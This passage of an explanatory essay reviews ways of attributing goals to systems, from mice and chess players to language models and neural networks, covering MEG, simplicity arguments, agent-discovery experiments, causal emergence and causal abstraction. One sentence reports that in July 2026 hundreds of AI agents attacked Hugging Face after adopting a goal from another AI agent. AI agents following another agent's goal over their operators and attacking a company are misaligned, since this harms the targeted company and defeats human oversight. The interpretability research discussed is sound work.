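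The first experiment tested a good policy that had been made worse by adding random moves. With random moves 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for a utility function that the neural network had learned. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 70% they were 0.003 and 0.10. The scores fell as expected, but the gap between the two sets of scores is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that the least-committal policies rarely make very serious mistakes, while the degraded policy was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The learned utility function could give the cliff a smaller penalty than the known reward did.

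The second experiment used the best possible policy each time but made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the known reward | Score for a learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a task is easy, many policies do well, so doing well is less evidence that a system is trying. The learned utility function keeps scoring highly because it can reward only the outcomes the system reaches. Suppose a mouse facing four doors always takes the first. If the cheese is only behind that door, the goal of getting cheese scores log 4 = 1.39. If there is cheese behind the first two doors, we can't predict from that goal which of them the mouse will take, and the score drops to 0.69. With cheese behind every door, the score is 0. But a utility function that rewards only the first door still predicts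 the mouse perfectly and scores 1.39. Similarly, the best policy in CliffWorld always went to the nearest goal squares, so it behaved like a policy with only those squares as its goal.

The table has two irregularities. The score for the known reward rose slightly between three goal squares and four. With one goal square, the learned utility function scored lower than the true reward. The best utility function can't score lower than the true reward if the network can represent both, so the search must have missed the best one. The learned score is only a lower bound, and this matters even on a grid of 40 squares.

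### What the calculation needs

To calculate a mouse's score, we also need to know what would have happened if it had moved differently, so even hours of video wouldn't be enough. For a task with many steps, this means running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but much harder for a company or a wild animal. The exact procedure also works out the value of every move in every state each time it adjusts β, and a game like chess has far too many states for that. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values from samples, but they ran only small experiments, on a laptop.

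They also warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses and applies only to the situations in which the system was observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different situations and get very different scores. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had earlier proposed looking at how a system's behavior changes when someone alters its environment, which may distinguish its real goals from those its behavior matches by accident.

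In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how well observers can predict what a system will do in new environments from its observed behavior. They assumed that an internal model of the world guides the system's behavior, and derived bounds on what it might do in those environments. These bounds limit any prediction based on behavior alone.

### Countries as agents

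Researchers have begun to apply the predictive approach to groups. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 simulated citizens, divided among five countries, voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but were harmed by the world's total pollution. The experimenters changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences alter that function.

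They compared the errors with those from always predicting the old pollution levels. The error was 95.0% smaller when countries used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which picks the level with the greatest total benefit to citizens and charges each citizen for the loss her vote causes the others. It was 88.6% smaller when countries used the median vote, and 9.3% larger when one citizen chosen at random decided for everyone.

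We should expect the first result, since a country that adds up its citizens' utilities with equal weights behaves like one coherent agent. With a random dictator, the country's utility function depends on who is drawn, so nobody could predict the outcome accurately before the draw. The comparison rather favors treating countries as agents, though, because its baseline assumes that nothing changes. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without giving countries goals, would have been a harder baseline to beat. Jørgensen and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

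### Language models

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG inside neural networks by considering utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. Two later studies of language models used different methods.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from ability by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done if it had fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model does no better than chance. In one task, the model builds a tower from blocks. Suppose random building produces a tower 40 cm high, and the model's measured skill at judging the height of blocks should allow it to build one of 100 cm. If it builds one of 70 cm, it scores 0.5. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the model's abilities.

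MEG handles ability differently, by scoring a system relative to the information that the causal model assumes it has. Suppose the mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. If the causal model assumes that the mouse can see the cheese, the mouse scores 0.19. If the causal model includes the smell, the mouse scores 0.69, because it makes the best choice it can every time. The observer therefore has to know what information the system has. For a language model, this is simple when everything is in the prompt, but much harder when the language model may have misread the prompt.

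Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on 300 grids, and compared its moves with the best ones. They gave it the whole map because language models do badly on partly visible grids, which makes it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of a goal. They estimated the model's policy by running it ten times on each grid, rather than from the probabilities it assigns to moves, because the chosen move's probability is close to 1 by the time the model has finished reasoning.

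The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids.

On other grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When there were two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% without a key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could be chance.

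A learned utility function could capture the model's attraction to keys. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal and slightly likes keys lets us predict which of two equally good routes it will take, which we can't do by assuming only that it wants to reach the goal. An observer who scored the model only on the goal it was given would count its detours as noise.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This helps with the problem of the mouse's nose, because some moves that look like mistakes on the real grid may be sensible on the grid as the model represents it. After the model reasoned about its move, its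 activations held less information about the layout and more about the next step.

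## Does prediction settle which goal a system has, and at which level?

Observers have to decide what a system's goal could be about before they can measure how well a goal predicts its behavior, and that decision can determine the result. For example, whether GPT-OSS-20B's detours toward useless keys count as noise depends on which goals an observer considers.

### A mouse that always goes left

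Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse always goes left, so it gets the cheese half the time by luck. MEG measures how much better than guessing we can predict a system's behavior by attributing a goal to it. The mouse's MEG is 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because assuming that it heads for the cheese predicts its choices no better than guessing. For the same behavior, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, when the goal variable is the mouse's own position and the goal is to be on the left.

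MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the observer allows goals about a system's own actions, anything that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. They therefore think it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it writes. A system can also get a misleadingly low score if it strongly pursues a goal that nobody thought to measure, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

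One precaution is to leave a system's actions out of the variables, but this doesn't help with the mouse, because being on the left is a result of its action, just as getting the cheese would be. A better test, which we applied to Dennett's lectern, is whether the goal of being on the left describes the mouse better than a plainer description does. "It always goes left" is just as short and predicts the same thing. If the mouse dug a tunnel to get to the left when someone blocked its path, we would have some reason to prefer the goal.

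The score also depends on what the observer counts as part of the system. Suppose a mouse goes left when a coin lands heads and right when it lands tails. If we count the coin as part of the mouse, the mouse moves at random and scores 0 for every goal. If we count the coin as part of its surroundings and allow goals about the coin, the mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of matching its side to the toss. Similarly, a machine that follows instructions may not look goal-directed unless the instruction is one of the variables.

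How goal-directed the mouse looks also depends on how finely the observer divides its options. Suppose there are two squares on the left and two on the right, and the mouse always picks one of the left squares at random. If we describe its options as two sides, it scores 0.69 for wanting to be on the left, which is the maximum. If we describe them as four squares, it still scores 0.69, but the maximum is 1.39, so it looks only half as goal-directed as it could be.

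### Two descriptions of one robot

We can compare rival levels of description by counting bits, as we did with bar code. In an invented example, a warehouse robot keeps choosing between two aisles. One description is that it wants to reach its shelf as quickly as possible. This takes 50 bits to state and predicts 90% of its choices. Another lists the shortcuts that the robot's program uses, such as turning left at a certain junction regardless of traffic. This takes 400 bits and predicts 99%.

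An efficient code takes about 0.47 bits per choice if the predictions are right 90% of the time, and about 0.08 if they are right 99% of the time. The totals below include the bits needed to state each description.

| Choices recorded | Listing every choice | Goal | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 73 | 404 |
| 500 | 500 | 284 | 440 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 988 | 562 |

With 50 choices, neither description is worth stating. With 500, the goal gives the shortest total, and with 2,000 the shortcuts do. The two totals are equal at about 900 choices. Someone who watched the robot for a morning and someone who watched it for a week could therefore disagree about the better level of description, even though the robot had not changed and neither had made a mistake.

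These totals leave out the effort of making the predictions. Suppose an observer needs a second to see which aisle is quicker, but a minute to work out which shortcuts apply. Predicting 2,000 choices would take her about 33 minutes using the goal and 33 hours using the shortcuts. The shortcuts would save her 426 bits, but each bit saved would take more than four and a half extra minutes. Dennett's Jones, who got rich by placing quick bets on a noisy pattern, would stick with the goal. A computer might look up a shortcut faster than it could plan a route, and then the shortcuts would save both bits and time.

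### The chess player who wants to lose

The two descriptions of the robot make different predictions, so data can favor one over the other. Other descriptions make exactly the same predictions as each other but attribute very different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether we could choose among such descriptions by taking the simplest, as Occam's razor recommends.

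They divided a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they supposed that she already knows what the person would do in every situation. She only has to work out which part of the behavior comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

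Suppose Leo plays chess at a club and usually plays well, but overlooks threats from knights. The following accounts all fit every move he would ever make.

| What Leo wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, but he overlooks knights |
| Nothing | He plays these moves whatever he wants |
| To play exactly the moves he plays | He picks the move he values most |
| To avoid exactly the moves he plays | He picks the move he values least |
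| To lose | As he would if he wanted to win and chose sensibly, but overlooked knights |

The first account is the one we would all give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, and they proved that these are almost as short as any account could be. Suppose the shortest program that plays Leo's moves takes a million bits. Any account that fits Leo must produce these moves, so it can't be much shorter. The account "he wants nothing and plays these moves" adds only a short instruction to the program, perhaps 50 bits long. The other two degenerate accounts also need only short additions. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible account gives the account on which Leo wants to lose, so those two are about equally long.

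How to help Leo depends on which goal he has. On the sensible account, a helper should warn him about knights. If he values exactly the moves he plays, a warning would only get in his way, and if he wants to lose, the helper should sabotage his game. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a helper who can't rule out any goal has no safe option either. Whatever it does, under some possible goal the result would be at least half as bad as the worst any helper could do.

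### Can simplicity be rescued?

The argument has a gap, because the proof doesn't show that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behavior.

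But the shortest account of complicated behavior may itself be complicated. If Leo were a chess program that searched for checkmate, its shortest description might well consist of a goal and a search. The degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the sensible one with something added. We don't know whether this is true of a human being, whose brain may not keep goals and planning apart. Even where it is true, the margin would be only a few dozen bits, and a different coding language could reverse it.

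Simplicity also can't tell us whether Leo wants to win or to lose. Programmers often write programs that minimize a loss instead of maximizing a score, and neither takes more bits than the other. Nobody concludes that such a program wants a high loss and keeps failing to get it, because we assume that a system usually does better than chance at getting what it wants. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a rule for attributing goals, and we couldn't have learned it by watching Leo.

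Armstrong and Mindermann considered some other remedies. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't help, because playing Leo's moves without consulting a goal takes no longer than playing them any other way. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complicated would rule out the three degenerate accounts, but not a combination that uses one of them in half of all positions and another in the rest. Resource rationality might in theory let us infer what the planner is like by treating biases as the best use of a limited brain. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

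They concluded that observers need what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. The conclusion doesn't show that every account of Leo is as good as any other, only that observers need more than his behavior and a preference for short descriptions to choose between accounts.

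Looking inside a system can help us tell which goal it has. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting as if his were stronger, and she matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and has guessed from his confidence that he will. If a program makes Alice's decisions, we can read it and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we have to know that a variable called "cards" stands for the cards, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. We could also watch Alice on a night when she knew Bob's hand, though we would interpret what she did using our ordinary assumptions about people.

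Measures such as MEG avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance, but behavior still doesn't determine the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that an observer who knows the planner and has unlimited data from one environment can work out the rewards only up to a certain kind of adjustment. For example, suppose we deduct five points from a woman's reward whenever she enters the kitchen and return them whenever she leaves. If she doesn't mind delay, she behaves as before, because the changes cancel out over a long series of visits.

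Watching her in other environments can reduce this ambiguity, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Suppose builders move the door, so the step that used to take her into the kitchen now takes her into the garden. The adjusted reward function still deducts five points for that step, but she never gets them back, so the function now predicts that she will take that step less often. No such change would distinguish the accounts of Leo, because they agree about what he would do in every environment.

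AI systems make the problem harder. When a dog eyes some unattended food, we can safely assume it wants the food, and then infer what it believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that we are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, so we have to infer both at once from its actions.

### In the eye of the beholder

The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

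Rajcic and Søgaard base part of their case on awkward examples for MEG. They say that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the definition would make every mouse goal-directed toward it. But MEG gives 0 for any goal that a system can't affect, so every mouse scores 0. In a footnote, they accept this figure but reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get here, so all mice are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. The mice do score equally, but MEG doesn't divide a score by the best score possible for that goal, so 0 still means that there is no evidence of the goal.

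They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Again, the score is 0 if the goal concerns only whether the mouse ends up there, but it could be higher if the goal also concerned which way the mouse went. So the example illustrates how much the score depends on the choice of variables, but it doesn't show that MEG gives absurd results.

Their point about precision is stronger. Does a mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a wide margin? An observer can separate some of these goals by putting the mouse in new situations, such as by offering it bread. But there is always a more specific goal that nobody has tested. Counting bits gives a partial answer, since we can prefer the goal with the shorter description until we find behavior that justifies a longer one. If the tennis player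 plays as hard at five games to nil as at five all, it may be worth adding the margin to the description.

Goals are also harder to identify when several agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese, and one sees the other heading away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, depending partly on what it expects the first to do. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and that the usual simplifications assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

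Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system would settle which goal it has either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks can realize the same goal in many ways. This is weak evidence about goals, though, because the tasks only involved sorting data points. Arghal and colleagues could read some of a language model's planned moves from its activations. Still, a mouse may pursue cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case no part of the mouse would fully specify its goal.

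Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in the right setting, and they would like researchers to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. They show that a score describes the relation between a system and a chosen model. That doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, because once someone has chosen the model, how well it fits the system doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

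### Why prediction might be enough

Someone who thinks that prediction does settle the question can accept that people choose what to predict, but deny that they choose the answer. Once we fix the data and a code not tailored to them, every description has a definite length, and the warehouse robot's owner can't make the shortcuts win at 500 choices by preferring them. As the data grow, the bits needed to state a description and the choice of coding language both matter less.

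Descriptions at different levels also nearly always make different predictions somewhere, and we can test them there. Suppose the warehouse moves its shelves after 2,000 choices, and the robot learns new shortcuts that are just as quick. The goal still predicts 90% of its choices, but the old list of shortcuts is now right only 70% of the time. An observer who still expected the list to be right 99% of the time would need about two bits to record each new choice, which is worse than having no description at all. After 500 more choices, the goal would again give the shorter total record, at about 1,220 bits compared with 1,560 for the list. If the robot had kept taking its old shortcuts past empty shelves, the goal would have predicted its choices less well, and we would have had good reason to doubt that the robot had that goal.

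If two descriptions never disagreed, a defender of this view could say there was nothing left to settle. Dennett was willing to say something similar even about Ella's two interpreters, who sometimes disagreed. The defender could then treat "Leo wants to win" and "Leo wants to lose and reverses everything" as two notations for the same state of mind. This is more plausible than it sounds, since anyone who used the second notation consistently would also know to reverse the goal before helping Leo.

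People also rely on prediction in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance an increasingly useful way to describe and predict AI agents, and notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after adopting a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. Asking only what their operators wanted would have been a poor way to predict what they would do. But the paper says that we still need precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

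### Why it may only rank levels for a purpose

This case gives a separate winner for each question, but people who ask at which level a system has goals usually want one answer. Waiting for more data could provide one, because if conditions stay the same, the more accurate description always wins eventually, however long it is. A complete description of the robot's circuits might take a billion bits, and with enough choices it would beat both the goal and the shortcuts. But if the eventual winner were the level that counts, no machine would have goals, and presumably no person would either. If we stop earlier, we have to decide when, and the data don't settle that.

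A follower of Dennett would say that the goal only has to save bits, even if another description does better. It saves bits from about 95 choices onward, which is a good reason to call it a real pattern. But the shortcuts also save bits, from about 435 choices onward, so both levels pass this test and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame. A frame consists of four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables we use to decide whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and we need some principle to rule this out. They mention Dennett's criterion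 of usefulness as one such principle, which could lead researchers to choose frames by how well they predict or explain.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They admit that they haven't given a formal definition of a frame or a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Velocity depends on a frame too, but a sailor has good reason to measure her speed relative to the seabed, because the rocks she needs to avoid are fixed to it. Similarly, the robot's owner, who wants to know when a parcel will arrive, should use the goal, and an engineer looking for the cause of a collision should use the shortcuts. Both can be right, though either could be mistaken about which description best serves their purpose.

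Prediction can show that some attributed goals are worthless, but we can use it to rank the others only after we say what we want to predict, under what conditions and with how much effort.

Even when everyone agrees on a system's goal and the level at which to attribute it, past behavior may not be enough to predict what the system will do next. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get as many successes as possible. It knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients: treatment A succeeds with 60% of them and B with 40%. Two in five of these patients have one kind of blood pressure, and the rest have another. Some new patients also take a second drug, which gives all of them the first kind. The AI's past choices may not be enough to predict which treatment it will choose for these new patients.

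Nobody can say which treatment the AI would choose, because two different beliefs about the world fit everything it has seen and done. Under one, A will succeed with 80% of the new patients and B with 20%. Under the other, A will succeed with 40% and B with 80%. The two beliefs differ only about the three in five patients whose blood pressure the drug would change, since the old records don't show how they would respond. The records do limit A's advantage to between −40 and +80 percentage points, compared with −100 to +100 without them. In other cases the limits are tight enough to rule out a choice, particularly when the new conditions were already common in the old data. Here, more records of the same kind would never reveal the AI's choice. To find out, someone would have to change a patient's blood pressure and see what happened.

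## Do experiments on a system's causes settle the level?

The case of the medical AI suggests that experiments can distinguish between descriptions that fit all the same observations. Perhaps they can also identify the level at which a system has goals.

Dennett's example of a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign shows why settling the level by experiment is attractive. Suppose restaurants with such signs also tend to have bright awnings. Someone who only watched might predict crowds from the awnings, but an owner can repaint hers and see that it makes no difference. She can then experiment on the sign. Changing the F to a T barely alters the lettering, but nobody comes in for a "Tree Lunch". Changing the wording to "Today's meal costs nothing" alters nearly all the lettering, yet draws about as many people as before. For this kind of reason, Dennett thought the intentional level was obviously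 the right one for predicting and explaining the sign's effect.

He was right about the crowd. But if the owner asks how soon the sign will fade, she should experiment on the paint, because the sign's meaning won't affect the fading. Her experiments pick out a level only once she has decided which effect she cares about.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used experiments like these to define an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

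They think compression can misjudge the rock because it uses only a system's behavior, and the rock behaves exactly as something trying to stop the water would. Compression also works poorly when a system has only two possible actions, because a list of what it does is already very short.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If it heads left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time. The test has five steps:

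1. Choose the variables. Here they are the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Find the rule behind each variable, such as the odds of slipping or the odds that the cheese is on the right. The mouse's way of choosing is a rule too.
3. Change one rule at a time, for long enough that the mouse can learn about the change, and see whether its way of choosing changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, it should head left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now makes the mouse slip 75% of the time, it should also head left.
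4. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the square it reaches no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, so reaching the square was only a means.
5. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop responding to changes in where the cheese is.

A variable whose rule passes these checks is a decision, and whatever it responds to for its own sake is the goal. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose the best action available. A resource-rational mouse might ignore a change that wasn't worth the effort of learning about, so the test could miss its goal.

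The answer also depends on how much of a system's history the experimenter includes. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. After training, the policy is frozen and won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

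### Different variables, different agents

Like MEG, the test depends on which variables the observer includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a factory builds it. If the variables are the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the test classifies the blueprint as a decision and accuracy as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out accuracy instead, the blueprint is again the decision, but its goal is now to produce that kind of thermometer. All three descriptions are reasonable, and each comes from a correct experiment.

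The choice of variables can even change how many agents an experimenter finds. Many reinforcement learning systems have a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks an action. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as pursuing high predictions from the critic, and the critic as pursuing accurate predictions. If an experimenter changes what the actions do to the world, the critic changes its predictions, but if she holds the critic fixed, the actor carries on as before. She therefore finds two agents, neither of which pursues reward for its own sake. If she leaves out the critic's predictions and looks only at the action, its effect on the world and the reward, she finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate and say that the second just has less detail. The experiments therefore support attributing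 one goal to the whole system and other goals to its parts.

The procedure can also merge agents we would want to treat as separate. When a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it.

### Can a coarser description do more causal work?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to use measurement to choose the level of description. He and his colleagues use *effective information*, a measure for systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. An experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and calculates how many bits of information the chosen state gives about the next one. The number is high when different states reliably lead to different next states. If a coarse description has more effective information than a fine one, Hoel calls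 the difference *causal emergence*.

The standard example has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so her uncertainty about it is two bits. Knowing that she set state 4 removes both bits. Knowing that she set any one of the other states leaves three equally likely next states, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so it removes only 0.42 bits. On average, knowing which state she set removes (2 + 3 × 0.42) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

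Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. Knowing which one the experimenter set removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the next state, so the coarse description has 1 bit of effective information, and causal emergence is 0.19 bits.

Merging doesn't always help. If we pair state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, effective information falls to about 0.08 bits. The measure therefore gives bad groupings low scores, but someone has to propose the groupings first, as the review *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) points out. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975, so checking every grouping soon becomes impossible as states are added.

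A more serious objection is that the experimenter intervenes differently at the two levels. She sets state 4 a quarter of the time when all four states are separate, but half the time when the other three are merged. If she also sets state 4 half the time at the fine level, and each of the others a sixth of the time, the fine description gives exactly 1 bit as well. In general, merging states can't add information about what happens next if the interventions stay the same. The coarse description in this example is shorter and keeps everything that matters, which is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't reveal any causal power that the fine description lacks. A defender could say that it is natural to set the states at each level equally often, but that is a convention, and the result depends on it.

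The measure may still track something of interest in biology. According to the same review, Brennan Klein and colleagues analyzed networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But even a convincing case of causal emergence needn't involve a goal, since the merged system in the example stays where it is, like the lectern.

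Hoel has since stopped looking for a single best level. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he argues that a system is best described by the set of scales that contribute to its causal workings, and he works out how much each one contributes. He calls a system more complex when many scales contribute. On this version of the theory, a system will often have no single right level.

### Swapping the insides of a neural network

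Hoel's experimenter sets the states of a whole system. Researchers who study neural networks can instead change one part of a network while it is running to test whether the network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the idea with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers.

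Suppose a network is given two diamonds, then a smiling face and a frowning one. The right answer is no, because only the first pair matches. The experimenter also runs the network on an input whose first pair is a star and a moon. She copies the part of the network's state that she thinks records "the first pair doesn't match" from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now treat both pairs as mismatched and answer yes. She repeats this with many inputs and scores the network by the share of swaps after which it answers as the algorithm would.

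The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm with that change.

In earlier work, Geiger and others found no separate groups of neurons that held the two intermediate answers in a network trained on this task. They located the answers after rotating the space of activations. Suppose that two neurons' activations add up to 4 when a pair matches and 2 when it doesn't, while the difference between them records something else. Neither neuron holds the answer alone, but a rotation can produce an axis along their sum. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and they discuss at length which ones to permit.

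The choice of which translations to allow between a network's internal states and an algorithm's steps matters a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if any translation is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for it. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the input. A flexible enough translation can then compute the algorithm's intermediate answers and find an internal state that makes the network give the required output.

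They also tested this on small language models called Pythia. Each sentence mentioned two people and described one giving something to the other, and the model had to complete it by naming the recipient. With a flexible translation, the swaps gave the expected answer every time, even in untrained models with random weights. With rotations and similar linear translations, the score came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

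The theorem guarantees only that a matching translation exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting and say that the translation may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. This reply is useful, but they tested their translations on data held back from training, so overfitting can't easily explain the perfect scores. Another reply is to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents nonlinearly, though researchers have found nonlinear representations in small networks trained on other tasks. The restriction is therefore a reasonable bet about how networks work, but if the bet is wrong for some network, the swaps could miss an algorithm that is there.

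This resembles the problem with the spy's message, which someone can make mean anything by choosing a long enough key after seeing the text. A researcher can take the same precautions here, by counting the length of the translation as part of the explanation and checking whether the same kind of translation works equally well on a network with random weights.

### Many explanations for one small network

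Limiting translations doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are. Another checks whether only the left is on and whether only the right is. The two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

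The network was small enough for an exhaustive search, which found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each do the whole task alone. On average, the researchers could read each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, which makes over 45,000 explanations. They also tested two algorithms by swapping internal states. Both passed, and the researchers found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every swap. The median number of explanations from the circuit search was 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 for networks with five.

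The problem may be unusually severe in networks this small, on tasks with so few possible inputs, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But the problem didn't obviously vanish with size. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 adequate circuits.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict and control a network, since every explanation that passes the swaps correctly predicts how a given change will affect the output. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs a further criterion. One candidate is simplicity, but they doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

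### Back to the mouse, Leo and the robot

An experimenter can distinguish a goal from a habit, for instance by blocking the path of the mouse that always goes left. If she moves all the cheese to the right, gives the mouse time to learn, and it still goes left, it probably isn't after cheese. Passive observers could reach the same conclusions, but only if the path happened to be blocked or the cheese happened to move.

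An experimenter can't so easily tell whether Leo, the chess player who overlooks knights, wants to win, because the rival accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann give of him predict the same behavior however his surroundings are changed. Swapping states inside his head might tell the accounts apart, but only if we already had good reason to translate one of those states as "winning" and not as "losing".

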